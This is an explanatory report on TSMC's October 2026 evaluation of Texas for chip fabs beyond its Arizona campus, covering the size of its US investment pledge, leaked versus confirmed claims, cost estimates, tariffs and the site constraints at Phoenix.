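# TSMC's evaluation of Texas for chip plants beyond Arizona (October 2026)

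## What is TSMC, and what does its $265 billion US pledge cover?

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced computer chips. On 15 October 2026 its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, confirmed that the company had sent teams to Texas to assess the state for chip production. He also confirmed talks about Terafab, the chip complex that Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla plan in Grimes County, Texas. Until then, TSMC's announced US expansion had centred on one campus in Phoenix, Arizona, for which the company has pledged $265 billion.

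### Foundries, fabs, process nodes and packaging

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. It runs chip factories, called fabs, but sells no chips of its own. Some other companies, such as Intel, both design chips and run fabs. A chip's design lays out its billions of transistors and the wiring between them. A fab builds many copies of the design at once, in layers, on a disc of silicon called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into separate chips, or dies.

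Each transistor is a switch. Deutscher (2026) explains in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* that a part called the gate switches another part, the channel, between conducting electricity and not conducting it, and that these two states stand for one and zero. Smaller transistors let a designer fit more of them on a chip and usually draw less power, so chipmakers have spent decades shrinking them. A process node is one generation of chipmaking technology, consisting of a particular transistor structure and the machines, materials and long sequence of steps that produce it.

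TSMC's recent nodes run from N4 and N3 to the newer N2, A16 and A14. These labels are now just names, and no single part of the transistor has the size in the label. News reports often read them as measurements, in nanometres for the N series and ångströms (tenths of a nanometre) for the A series, and write "3-nanometre" for N3 or "1.4-nanometre" for A14. In practice, nodes differ in speed, power and density. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held on 16 July, Wei said a chip on A14 should run 10 to 15% faster than one on N2 at the same power, or use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed, with close to 20% more circuitry in the same area. TSMC plans trial runs of A14 in 2027 and volume production, when a fab makes chips for customers in quantity, in 2028.

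A finished die needs a package to connect it to the rest of the machine. Advanced packaging joins several chips, such as a processor and its memory, into one unit. One method places the dies on an interposer, which Deutscher describes as a chip-sized network through which they exchange data. A cheaper method, fan-out packaging, links a processor's parts with tiny wires and is popular with phone makers. Packaging can limit the supply of AI chips even when fabs deliver enough wafers. In July Wei told analysts that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting its customers' growth, and he welcomed the prospect of a rival packaging technology meeting some of the demand.

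### Why Nvidia, Apple and AMD depend on TSMC

Nvidia designs the processors that train and run most large AI systems, Apple designs the chips in its phones and computers, and AMD designs processors for PCs and data centres. None of the three owns a plant that could make them. TSMC produces over 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026). A company that wants large quantities of chips made with the newest process therefore has few other suppliers to choose from.

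TSMC's revenue was $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI processors, accounted for 66% of it and smartphones for 22%. Nodes labelled 7 nanometres or smaller accounted for 77% of wafer revenue. Wei added that almost all the companies designing central processors for AI data centres are also TSMC customers, whichever of the three competing processor architectures they use.

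Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also offer foundry services, and an analyst on the July call asked Wei whether customers might leave for them. Wei answered that choosing a foundry is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven", a line he credited to a customer. He estimated that a chip designer needs about five years to learn a node's properties, make test chips on it, adapt the product to it and reserve production capacity. Wei has an obvious interest in making a switch sound difficult, but customers do have to spend engineering time converting a design from one company's node to another's.

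Because of the same lead times, TSMC decides what to build from its customers' product plans several years ahead. It also consults the customers' customers, mainly the large cloud companies that buy AI processors. Wei acknowledged that customers give ambitious forecasts in good faith but that together these exceed actual demand, so TSMC marks them down and also checks the progress of individual data centres. Its decisions about where to put fabs then determine where much of the American chip industry has its products made.

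### The Arizona campus in December 2026

The Phoenix site covers about 2,000 acres. One fab there is in volume production. It has made chips on the N4 process since late 2024, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority, the state's economic development agency, cited in EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026). Deutscher reports that at a ceremony on the site on 4 December 2026, Apple's executive chair, Tim Cook, said the number of Apple chips from Arizona would exceed 100 million by the end of the year, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said millions of processors had shipped.

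The second fab will make chips on N3. TSMC first planned to start production there in 2026, then in early 2024 delayed it to 2027 or 2028. In January 2026 Wei moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers had urged the company to hurry, as Focus Taiwan reported in *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). By October the building was complete and workers were installing equipment. Wei then narrowed the target to the third quarter of 2027, according to the Chinese text of the October earnings call in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*. In December TSMC again announced the date as the "second half of 2027", which is consistent with the third-quarter target.

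Work on the next three fabs is at earlier stages. Evertiq (2025) quoted Wei in May 2025 as saying TSMC had recently broken ground on the third. In January 2026, TSMC was applying for permits for a fourth fab and its first Arizona packaging plant. By April it had started initial construction of both, a spokesperson confirmed to the Phoenix Business Journal (*TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*, 2026). Construction of the fifth fab, which TSMC also calls the fifth phase of the campus, began with the 4 December ceremony. It has no public production date (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026).

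In January 2026, Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) gave target dates of 2030 for fabs three to six and 2028 for two packaging plants. These dates are rough guides at best, because the article still had the second fab starting by 2028, a date that Wei had replaced the day before.

The ceremony also opened an expansion that TSMC calls the South Campus, which covers about 900 acres of the site. Electronics360 had reported in January that TSMC was paying $197 million for more Arizona land, with room for at least five further fabs. The new campus adds A14, TSMC's 1.4-nanometre process, to the Arizona roadmap, but TSMC has not specified how many of the fabs will use it. At the ceremony, President Donald Trump described the fifth fab as the first plant that would make 1.4-nanometre chips, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says TSMC's Planned Arizona Investment Will Reach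 $365 Billion* (2026). TSMC has published nothing that supports this claim. It schedules A14 for volume production in 2028 without naming the fab, and it has given no date for the fifth Arizona fab.

The full plan is for 12 plants and a research and development centre. According to the Arizona Commerce Authority, ten of the plants are fabs and two are packaging plants. On that count, TSMC would still have five fabs and one packaging plant to start after the December ceremony. Wei expects the project to create 40,000 construction jobs, 18,000 jobs at TSMC and another 20,000 indirectly.

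### How the pledge grew from $12 billion to $265 billion

TSMC's plan for 12 plants in Arizona began as one project, which the company then enlarged four times. EconoTimes lists every step except the one in December 2022, when TSMC added a second fab and raised the plan to about $40 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) confirms the last three totals.

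| Date | Total announced | What the total covered |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | The original Arizona project |
| December 2022 | About $40 billion | Two fabs |
| April 2024 | More than $65 billion | Three fabs |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | 12 fabs and packaging plants, and the research centre |

Each figure replaces the one above it, so the $265 billion includes the original $12 billion and covers the fab that already makes chips for Apple and AMD. News stories sometimes describe only the latest addition, which makes it easy to count money twice.

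The July 2026 step raised the number of plants from eight to 12. The Commerce Department describes the four additions as semiconductor manufacturing facilities. Wei told an analyst there would be "probably additional four or more fabs" and agreed that this number combined wafer fabs with packaging plants. In his prepared remarks, he had described several fabs for N2 and later nodes, as well as packaging plants. The total of 12 is firm enough to use, but the mix of buildings may change and the number could grow.

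The Commerce Department attributed the July increase to the trade and investment deal that the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026, while TSMC's Wei cited demand from leading American customers and support from federal, state and city governments.

### A plan with no completion date

The $265 billion is what TSMC has announced it intends to invest, and the Commerce Department calls it "total planned investment". TSMC has already spent some of it in Phoenix, but it has neither spent nor contracted for the full amount.

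On the July call, Wei gave no fixed schedule for the Arizona expansion. When Sunny Lin of UBS asked how TSMC would add capacity there over the coming years, Wei said it would depend on the market. Mehdi Hosseini of Susquehanna then asked whether the new $100 billion would take three years or five. Wei said TSMC had a plan but no fixed dates yet, and was trying to move quickly. Jeff Su, TSMC's head of investor relations, repeated that everything depended on what customers needed.

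TSMC's capital expenditure, its yearly spending on plants and equipment, gives a sense of how long the plan might take. The company spent nearly $41 billion worldwide in 2025, according to AZ Central's *Is TSMC poised for more expansion in Phoenix amid AI boom?* (2026). In July it raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. The $265 billion pledge equals about six and a half years of spending at the 2025 level, or a little over four years at the level budgeted for 2026.

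TSMC's capital budget also covers new fabs in Japan and the 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants it is building in Taiwan over the next several years. If half of a budget the size of 2026's went to Phoenix every year, $265 billion would take more than eight years to spend. This is only an illustration, because TSMC doesn't publish Arizona's share, part of the money is already spent, and chief financial officer Wendell Huang expects capital expenditure over the next three years to be well above that of the past three. The estimate is consistent with what TSMC has revealed about timing, as the Phoenix Business Journal reported in April that construction under the earlier $165 billion plan already extended beyond 2030.

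The plan has no schedule, so TSMC can slow down if demand for AI chips weakens. The July announcement set no deadline for building the twelfth plant. TSMC has already changed its Arizona dates, delaying the planned start of its first two fabs and then, in 2026, bringing the second one forward. It has only increased the size of the plan, each time before finishing the previous version.

### The dispute over $365 billion

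On 4 December 2026, Trump joined Wei at the groundbreaking for the fifth fab, along with Cook and the chief executives of several TSMC customers, including AMD's Su (AMD, 2026). Wei told the audience that TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion in the project. Trump then said that this took the company's total to $365 billion.

Several news organisations reported the sum the same way that afternoon and evening. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) gave $365 billion as the potential total for Phoenix, and Deutscher described the $100 billion as an addition to the $265 billion. EconoTimes also reported the addition, but noted that the latest formal statements from TSMC and the US government still gave $265 billion.

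TSMC corrected the figure the same day. A spokesperson told Reuters that the $100 billion was the amount Wei had already mentioned on the July earnings call, and the company wrote in an email that "TSMC's official investment in Arizona remains US$265 billion". Asked about the difference between the two announcements, a White House official reaffirmed the total of $365 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

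This report uses TSMC's figure of $265 billion, because TSMC would spend the money and the rest of the evidence agrees with it. Before Wei attended the groundbreaking of the fifth fab, EconoTimes's *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026) had described that fab as part of the $100 billion commitment of 16 July. TSMC's announcement of the groundbreaking gave $265 billion, according to *張忠謀圓夢！台積亞利桑那5廠動土 黃仁勳也來祝賀* (2026), from the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網. The increase of March 2025 added three fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, and the increase of July 2026 added four more plants. Another $100 billion would probably have added plants too, but the count was still 12 after the December ceremony.

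The wording probably caused much of the confusion. TSMC had announced "an additional $100 billion" in March 2025 and again in July 2026, so a listener in Phoenix who heard the phrase once more could reasonably have thought it meant a third $100 billion.

An earlier episode gives some reason not to dismiss the White House figure as a guide to future investment. On 1 July 2026 Fox Business quoted Trump as saying of TSMC in Arizona that "they just announced they're going to double the size". Focus Taiwan noted that the company had not publicly confirmed any new investment. Two weeks later TSMC announced an increase from $165 billion to $265 billion, which was about 60% rather than a doubling. A further increase in Arizona may well follow. But TSMC had not yet commented when Trump spoke in July, whereas in December it rejected the higher number when asked directly.

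### Whether Texas is inside the pledge

TSMC has consistently described the money as an investment in Arizona. On the July call, Wei said "we would like to announce an additional USD100 billion investment in Arizona". When Lin referred to a total of $265 billion in Arizona, neither Wei nor his colleagues corrected her, and Wei named the state again in his answer. In its December email to Reuters, written to settle this sort of question, TSMC called the $265 billion its investment in Arizona. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* also describes the sum this way and ties it to the 12 facilities.

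If the whole $265 billion is for Arizona, a Texas plant would be in addition to it. The list of buildings leads to the same conclusion, because the state agency's ten fabs and two packaging plants account for all 12 facilities, leaving no unassigned fab for TSMC to place elsewhere.

Federal statements are less clear about location. The Commerce Department's release places the new $100 billion in Arizona, and Fortune (2026) describes the earlier $165 billion as a commitment to build plants there, with six fabs planned. The release describes the full $265 billion of planned investment and the 12 facilities as "in the United States", which could leave room for a second state, but the national wording seems to reflect what the department wanted to emphasise. Deutscher's remark that "much of" the $265 billion will go to Phoenix also hints that some could go elsewhere, but the article doesn't say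 where, and TSMC's own statements don't mention a remainder.

Neither the July call nor the December correction addresses Texas, so the view that a Texas plant would be additional to the pledge is an inference from how TSMC describes Arizona. That inference is fairly strong for the plan as it stood in early December 2026, but weaker for what TSMC would announce if it chose to build in Texas. Because the pledge has no schedule and no contract behind the full amount, the company could postpone one of the later Phoenix fabs, build in Texas first, and present both as a single American programme under the old total. It could also announce a new, larger total, as it has at each previous expansion. Wei's October remarks fit the second course better, since he spoke of Texas as one of the opportunities for expansion outside Arizona.

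## What did TSMC say about Texas in October 2026, and what had been reported before?

Reports of a possible Texas project appeared about two weeks before Wei's remarks and were more specific than anything he later confirmed.

### The first reports

In late September 2026 Economic Daily News, a Taiwanese business newspaper, reported that TSMC was planning a second manufacturing hub in the United States. Its unnamed sources said the hub could have as many as six advanced fabs and mentioned Dallas as a possible location. TrendForce's English summary of 29 September, *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Texas Expansion That Could Top US$265B* (2026), included a prediction that total investment could exceed TSMC's $265 billion commitment because the new fabs would probably use more advanced nodes.

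Bloomberg published its own report on 1 October, citing people familiar with TSMC's plans. Stan wrote in *TSMC eyes a multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips* (2026) that TSMC was considering a Texas campus of several fabs, each costing at least $20 billion, and that the plans were at an early stage. TSMC declined to comment on market rumours. According to Stan, the company had also considered Singapore, and the Texas campus depended on Congress extending a 35% federal tax credit for chip factories. Without an extension, companies had to start construction by the end of December to qualify.

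One Texas fab would cost about twice as much as TSMC's only European project, a joint venture in Dresden. Stan gives the Dresden project's total budget as a little over €10 billion, for a plant that will make 40,000 wafers a month. The plant will run processes from 28 down to 12 nanometres, several generations behind the ones used for Nvidia's and Apple's chips, and newer processes need more machines and more expensive ones.

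Both reports describe a campus in Texas with more than one fab. Only the Taiwanese newspaper gave a number of fabs and a city, while the price per fab came from Bloomberg. Both relied on anonymous sources, possibly the same ones, so the second report is fairly weak confirmation of the first.

By 3 October, the Taiwanese press was treating Texas as one of the main topics for TSMC's next earnings call. 三立新聞網's *赴德州建第2園區？* listed it alongside the 2027 budget, the nodes after A14 and possible price increases. The same day, Musk acknowledged on X that his companies were discussing Terafab with TSMC.

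### Wei's answer on 15 October

Wei did not mention Texas in his prepared remarks. According to the Chinese transcript that 张 published, Wei discussed demand for AI chips and then TSMC's construction in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. He said the company would build five or six plants overseas over the next few years, in addition to those in Taiwan. The projects already under way in Arizona, Japan and Germany are enough to account for that number, so it is not evidence of an unannounced plant in Texas.

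Texas came up in the question session, when an analyst asked about TSMC's plans in the United States. Wei first said that most of the large customers "are in the U.S., and they request TSMC to increase the ..." (Duprey, *Taiwan Semiconductor Wants In on SpaceX's Terafab*, 2026). He also mentioned help from the US government, according to 黃's report for the Taiwanese site Newtalk (*台積電法說》合作Terafab有譜？*, 2026). The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 paraphrased him as saying that TSMC had therefore recently widened its search for another opportunity outside Arizona (*台積電第三季多賺68% 正評估德州建廠可能*, 2026).

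"Texas is one," Wei went on, according to *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab* (Zhang, 2026). ABC News quotes his next sentence as "We sent the teams to Texas to do all the evaluation." Zhang's version has "send" instead of "sent", which would leave open whether anyone had gone yet, but in the Chinese transcript, too, TSMC had already sent the teams. Wei added that TSMC was still deliberating. 黃 reported that the company had made no formal investment decision.

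This statement is narrower than some of the coverage suggested. Duprey put the remark about customers under a heading about them pushing TSMC towards Texas, but in the quoted words they want more capacity in the United States, with no state named. "Texas is one" also implies that TSMC had other places in mind, which Wei did not name.

In the same answer, Wei confirmed the Terafab talks. An analyst then asked whether TSMC would own and operate the plants under discussion. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／德州建廠有機會？* describes the choice as running a plant alone or sharing it, as TSMC does in JASM, its Japanese joint venture. Wei said that either was possible but that TSMC had to run the fab. ABC News applied this condition to any plant in Texas, while Zhang linked it to Terafab. TSMC would run a fab of its own in any case, so the condition matters only if another company owns part of the plant. Wei's answer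 shows that he had not ruled out a partner in Texas.

ABC News wrote that Wei was confirming earlier media reports. He confirmed that TSMC was looking at Texas, which the company had declined to do two weeks before. He did not confirm the reported six fabs, Dallas or the price of $20 billion.

### What TSMC left out

Zhang noted that TSMC had not announced an investment amount for Texas, selected a site or disclosed a construction timetable. Wei also did not say how many fabs TSMC might build there or which process node they would use, so outsiders cannot estimate the cost well. A single N3 fab and several A14 fabs would be very different investments. Without a timetable, it is also unclear whether the Texas fabs would compete with the later Phoenix fabs for money and engineers or be built after them.

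TSMC left its 2026 capital expenditure budget unchanged and said it was too early to give figures for later years, according to 张. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, repeated his July forecast of much higher spending over three years. He first made that forecast when TSMC was talking only about Arizona, so it isn't evidence of planned spending in Texas.

### Which claims came from TSMC

In the days after the call, commentators drew their own conclusions. Quasim (2026), in *TSMC explores Texas expansion as AI chip demand outpaces production*, wrote that a Texas investment would come on top of the $265 billion. That fits how TSMC describes the pledge, but Quasim did not quote TSMC saying so. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reported that people in the chip supply chain thought the call showed TSMC asserting its bargaining power more and more openly. Chen's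 sources were unnamed too, but they were interpreting a public event, not leaking a plan.

Their reading is plausible. Wei said on the call that demand was still far above what TSMC could supply, and a company in that position can insist on running a fab that someone else helps to pay for. It also loses very little by publicly mentioning a second state while Congress is considering a tax credit and local governments are competing for plants. TSMC therefore had a reason to talk about the evaluation whether or not it expected to build, but that doesn't mean the evaluation was a bluff.

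The table separates TSMC's statements from the leaks and from the commentators' conclusions.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Large US customers want more American capacity | Stated by TSMC |
| TSMC is looking outside Arizona, and Texas is one option | Stated by TSMC |
| TSMC has sent teams to Texas and is still deliberating | Stated by TSMC |
| TSMC must run the fab, whoever owns it | Stated by TSMC |
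| A second US hub would have up to six fabs, possibly in Dallas | Unnamed sources, in Economic Daily News |
| A Texas campus would have several fabs at $20 billion or more each | Unnamed sources, in Bloomberg |
| The campus depends on Congress extending the tax credit | Stan, apparently from Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| Investment could exceed $265 billion because of the newer nodes | Inferred, in Economic Daily News |
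| Texas spending would come on top of the $265 billion | Inferred by Quasim |
| Customers are pushing TSMC towards Texas in particular | Inferred by Duprey |
| TSMC used the call to assert its bargaining power | Inferred by Chen's supply-chain sources |

### Could the Texas hub cost more than $265 billion?

The prediction in Economic Daily News may mean that the Texas hub alone could cost more than $265 billion, or that Texas could push TSMC's total for the United States above that amount.

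The wording favours the first reading. In TrendForce's headline, the Texas expansion itself tops $265 billion. The reason given for the high cost, that the new fabs would probably use more advanced nodes, makes most sense as a comparison between Texas and Arizona. TSMC's American total is already $265 billion, so if Texas is additional, even one more fab on an old node would take the total past that figure, and advanced nodes wouldn't be needed to explain it.

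The available figures, however, are evidence against the first meaning. Six fabs would have to cost about $44 billion each to reach $265 billion, and every other available figure is far lower. TSMC's July increase for Arizona averages at most $25 billion a plant, even though the plants include fabs for N2 and later nodes. Across the whole Arizona programme, the ten fabs would average $26.5 billion even if they used the entire $265 billion, leaving nothing for the two packaging plants or the research centre.

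TSMC later filed an application for a plant in Brazos County, and Downing (2026) reported the plant's cost in November in *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*.

| Basis for the estimate | Cost per plant | Cost of six |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg's minimum | $20 billion | $120 billion |
| Brazos County application | $22.6 billion | About $136 billion |
| July 2026 increase for Arizona, spread over four plants | $25 billion | $150 billion |
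| Whole Arizona pledge, spread over ten fabs | $26.5 billion | $159 billion |
| Needed for a $265 billion Texas hub | About $44 billion | $265 billion |

Fabs get more expensive with each node, and these comparisons come mostly from earlier ones. Wei said on the October call that TSMC will start using High-NA EUV lithography machines, which are new and more expensive, in 2030. That could raise the price of later fabs, but hardly enough to double it. The Brazos County plant is for 2-nanometre or more advanced chips and would start production in 2031, so its $22.6 billion price should already include much of the increase. A hub could also contain packaging plants and laboratories, but at $26.5 billion a fab, these would have to cost another $106 billion.

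The sum is also large compared with TSMC's worldwide budget. In October, according to 张, analysts on average forecast that the company would spend $75 billion on capital expenditure in 2027, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. A $265 billion hub would equal about three and a half years of TSMC's total capital spending at the average forecast, which also has to cover Taiwan, Japan and Phoenix.

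So Economic Daily News probably meant the Texas hub alone, and the estimate is probably wrong. The numbers support the second meaning. Six fabs at Bloomberg's minimum price would bring the American total to $385 billion if TSMC also carried out its full Arizona plan.

Even $120 billion is too uncertain to use as a budget for Texas. It multiplies six fabs, the largest number in one anonymous report, by $20 billion, the lowest price per fab in another. Neither TSMC nor Bloomberg's sources gave such a total. Stan described the campus as worth tens of billions of dollars, which suggests two to four fabs at that price.

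### What an evaluation involves

A chipmaker's evaluation team works out whether a site could support a fab and what the fab would cost there. An advanced fab runs day and night, so the team checks how much electricity the local grid can deliver and how often it fails. The fab also needs a large supply of water and a way to treat its waste water. Engineers measure ground vibration, because the machines print features far smaller than a bacterium and a nearby railway can disturb them. The team looks for room to add fabs later, suppliers of very pure gases and chemicals, and enough technicians to hire. Lawyers and accountants review permits, taxes and subsidies. The company then compares the site with the alternatives, which for TSMC would include building the next fab in Phoenix.

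All this can take many people several months, but it costs very little compared with building a fab, and the company can stop at any point. It may also evaluate several places at once, knowing that it will reject most of them.

Buying land is a firmer step. TSMC had bought a second plot in Arizona by January 2026, according to StatementDog's call transcript, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, and six months later it announced more plants in the state. But the plot's $197 million price is only about 1% of the cost of a $20 billion fab, so a company can afford to buy a site early and leave it empty until it needs the capacity.

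TSMC's directors approve the larger sums by voting on capital appropriations, which management may then spend on construction and equipment. The company publishes the totals after board meetings, but they usually cover many projects, so outsiders can't always tell which site will get the money. Cancelling becomes expensive once management has signed construction contracts and ordered machines.

As of 15 October, TSMC had not announced a land purchase or a board vote for Texas, and it had not chosen a site. Companies that wanted the federal tax credit under the existing rules had 11 weeks left to start construction.

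## Why would TSMC look beyond Arizona?

Wei cited customer requests as his reason for looking outside Arizona. Those requests explain why TSMC would build more fabs in the United States, but not why it would need a second state. TSMC has yet to start half of its 12 planned Phoenix plants, and it could extend the plan there again. Most of the pressures on TSMC to build in America apply equally to Phoenix and Texas, so the case for Texas depends on what a second site would add.

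### Demand in the third quarter of 2026

TSMC's revenue from July to September was NT$1.49 trillion, 51% more than a year earlier, and its net profit rose 69% to NT$763.1 billion, according to ABC News. In US dollars, revenue was $46.7 billion, above the range TSMC had forecast in July. 张 reports that the company expected $52.3–54.3 billion in the fourth quarter and growth of about 44% for the whole year.

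Wei told analysts that demand "is still far above our capability today to supply". In July, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank suggested that customers would buy 30 to 50% more of the most advanced chips than TSMC could make, and asked whether even that was too low. Wei called the gap "very big" but declined to give a figure. In October, TSMC forecast that supply would be even tighter in 2027, as 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* for the Korean news site iNews24.

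TSMC's accounts support Wei's description of its chips as scarce, though a supplier benefits from saying so. The company kept 66.4% of its revenue after production costs, even though the expensive early months of 2-nanometre production reduced that share, as Focus Taiwan noted in *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). It would have been very unlikely to keep that much with idle fabs.

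Investors were more worried about the future. Technology shares fell across Asia on the day of the call, and 박 lists doubts about the pace of AI development, the return on data centres and the cost of borrowing. TSMC answered that its checks on data centres also cover cloud companies' finances and electricity supply, and that it still finds more demand than it can meet.

Wei said in July that he expected very strong demand until 2029 or 2030, possibly with a dip on the way. The Texas plant in TSMC's Brazos County application would start production in 2031, so the present shortage can't justify it by itself. TSMC would have to believe that demand will stay high well into the 2030s.

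TSMC has the money to expand. In the third quarter, it spent $13.8 billion of its $60–64 billion capital budget for 2026, and its operations brought in about twice what it spent. It ended September with $126 billion in cash and securities.

TSMC is already building at many sites. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* gives the worldwide total as nearly 25 fabs, while the transcript 张 published gives nearly 20. The lower number better fits Wei's breakdown of 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad. Chipmaking equipment is a bigger constraint than money, since TSMC described the supply as tight. A Texas fab would need the same machines as a Phoenix fab, so building in Texas would not relieve the shortage.

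### Why American customers want American fabs

According to EconoTimes, TSMC expects its customers Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm to benefit from more production and packaging in the United States. In his reported answer in October, Wei did not discuss these customers' motives, which probably differ by company.

Some customers may care more about how many wafers they can get than about which country makes them. TSMC also faces limits in Taiwan. When an analyst asked about power on the January earnings call, management named electricity in Taiwan as its first concern, according to StatementDog's summary. A fab in the United States adds capacity without drawing on Taiwan's grid.

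Customers also have reason to worry about depending on Taiwan. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. A blockade or a severe earthquake could stop most of the world's supply of advanced chips. American fabs offer only partial protection until the United States also has enough advanced packaging. TSMC's Arizona packaging plants are not yet running, so AI processors that need its most advanced packaging still depend on Taiwan even when their wafers are made in Arizona.

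Tariffs give customers a third motive, because the company that imports a chip pays the duty on it.

Because American chips cost more, customers' purchases are better evidence of demand than their requests. In July 2025 AMD's Lisa Su put the premium for chips from Arizona at more than 5% but less than 20%. TSMC intends to keep charging for the difference. Wei said in October that prices would vary with the place of production and the technology, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*. Customers that pay this premium value something about American production, but the payment doesn't show whether it is security, lower tariffs or getting chips sooner.

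None of these motives favours Texas over Arizona. A phone maker worried about a blockade of Taiwan gets the same protection from either state.

### What limits the Phoenix site

In his reported remarks about Texas, Wei didn't mention a shortage of land, water, power or workers in Phoenix. TSMC has discussed some of these problems at other times, but any link between them and its evaluation of Texas is an inference.

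**Land.** TSMC has already responded to limited space in Arizona by buying a second piece of land there. Tuan and Gorin reported in *TSMC Sees Strong 2026 on AI Demand, Plans More Overseas Spending* that Wei pointed only to this purchase when investors pressed him in January for details of the US expansion. The Arizona site, including the new land (now the South Campus), has room for at least 11 fabs, and the current plan uses ten. TSMC therefore has enough land for everything it has announced, but perhaps not for another large expansion. If it expects to need one in the 2030s, it has to start looking for land well before the last Phoenix fab is finished.

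Phoenix lies in a desert and takes part of its water from the overused Colorado River. Fabs use large amounts of very pure water to rinse wafers, but they can clean and reuse much of it. TSMC has planned an on-site treatment plant and aims to recycle about 90% of the fabs' water. The company treats water as a problem it can solve with engineering, while outsiders suggest it might limit the site's size.

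**Power.** A dozen plants would need a great deal of electricity in a region where data centre operators are also requesting more. Power is therefore a plausible limit, though this is again an inference. TSMC said in October that it had sent teams to check electricity supplies in the United States, but they were checking whether its customers' data centres had enough power to run the chips they were ordering. That has little to do with whether Phoenix can supply another fab.

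**Construction labour.** In July 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 and publicly blamed a shortage of workers skilled in installing chipmaking equipment. It now has several plants under construction at the site at once, and Intel and the packaging company Amkor have projects nearby. Expanding to a second state could let TSMC build more plants at the same time. The gain would be limited because specialised crews travel between projects, and in Texas TSMC would compete for them with Samsung's plant in Taylor and with Terafab.

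A single local failure could affect several fabs on one campus, because they share power lines, water and gas suppliers. The journalist Tim Culpan reported that a power failure at a supplier's gas plant in September 2025 interrupted production at TSMC's Arizona fab and ruined wafers. With ten fabs in one place, a similar fault could do much more damage.

A Texas site would spread this risk but not remove it. The state's grid failed during the winter storm of February 2021, and Samsung's fab in Austin stopped production for weeks. A second site can serve as a backup only if it runs the same processes and customers have already approved its chips. If Phoenix made N3 chips and Texas made only newer ones, neither could easily take over the other's orders.

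Labour and land are the most convincing of these reasons. Both affect how fast and how much TSMC can expand, which fits Wei's account of customers asking for more capacity. Concern about a local failure probably adds to Texas's appeal but seems unlikely to justify a new campus by itself.

### Tariffs and the agreement with Taiwan

In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan announced a trade agreement, which Quasim summarises as a plan to cut tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15% in exchange for large investments in American chipmaking. The tariff had been 20%. Taiwanese companies were to invest at least $250 billion, and Taiwan's government was to provide credit guarantees for another $250 billion.

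The 15% rate covers Taiwanese goods in general. Chips come under a separate law, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president tax imports that threaten national security. On 14 January, Trump used it to impose a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips. His order exempted chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses, so it cost most of TSMC's customers little at first. The order also raised the possibility of a much broader chip tariff later.

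The agreement links relief from Section 232 tariffs to construction in the United States. The Commerce Department's January fact sheet sets out two allowances:

- While a Taiwanese company is building new American chip capacity, it may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying the tariff. Imports above that limit pay a reduced rate.
- Once the company has finished the project, it may import 1.5 times the new capacity without paying the tariff.

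Suppose TSMC builds a fab for 20,000 wafers a month. During the approved construction period, TSMC could import chips equivalent to 50,000 wafers a month tariff-free. After completion, the allowance would fall to 30,000, although the fab would by then be producing 20,000 wafers a month in the United States. A company that wants to keep a large allowance therefore has some reason to start its next fab as the last one opens.

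The value of this allowance depends on the tariff. It is worth nothing for chips that are already exempt, but a lot if the tariff is high and covers most chips. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, warned in January that Taiwanese chipmakers that did not build in the United States would probably face a 100% tariff.

This pressure helps explain why TSMC keeps adding American plants, even though Wei prefers to talk about customers. The two explanations overlap, because many customers want American chips partly to avoid tariffs. But the allowance depends on capacity anywhere in the United States, so a fab in Phoenix would earn TSMC the same allowance as an identical one in Texas. The 35% federal tax credit is also available in both states. Only state and local incentives, such as Texas's relief from school property taxes, can give one state an advantage over the other.

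### Why one large site might be better

Chipmakers like to build their fabs next to each other. Engineers can walk from one building to the next when a machine malfunctions, and a new fab can borrow experienced staff from its neighbour. Suppliers of gases, chemicals and spare parts will open a local plant to serve several fabs, but may not for just one.

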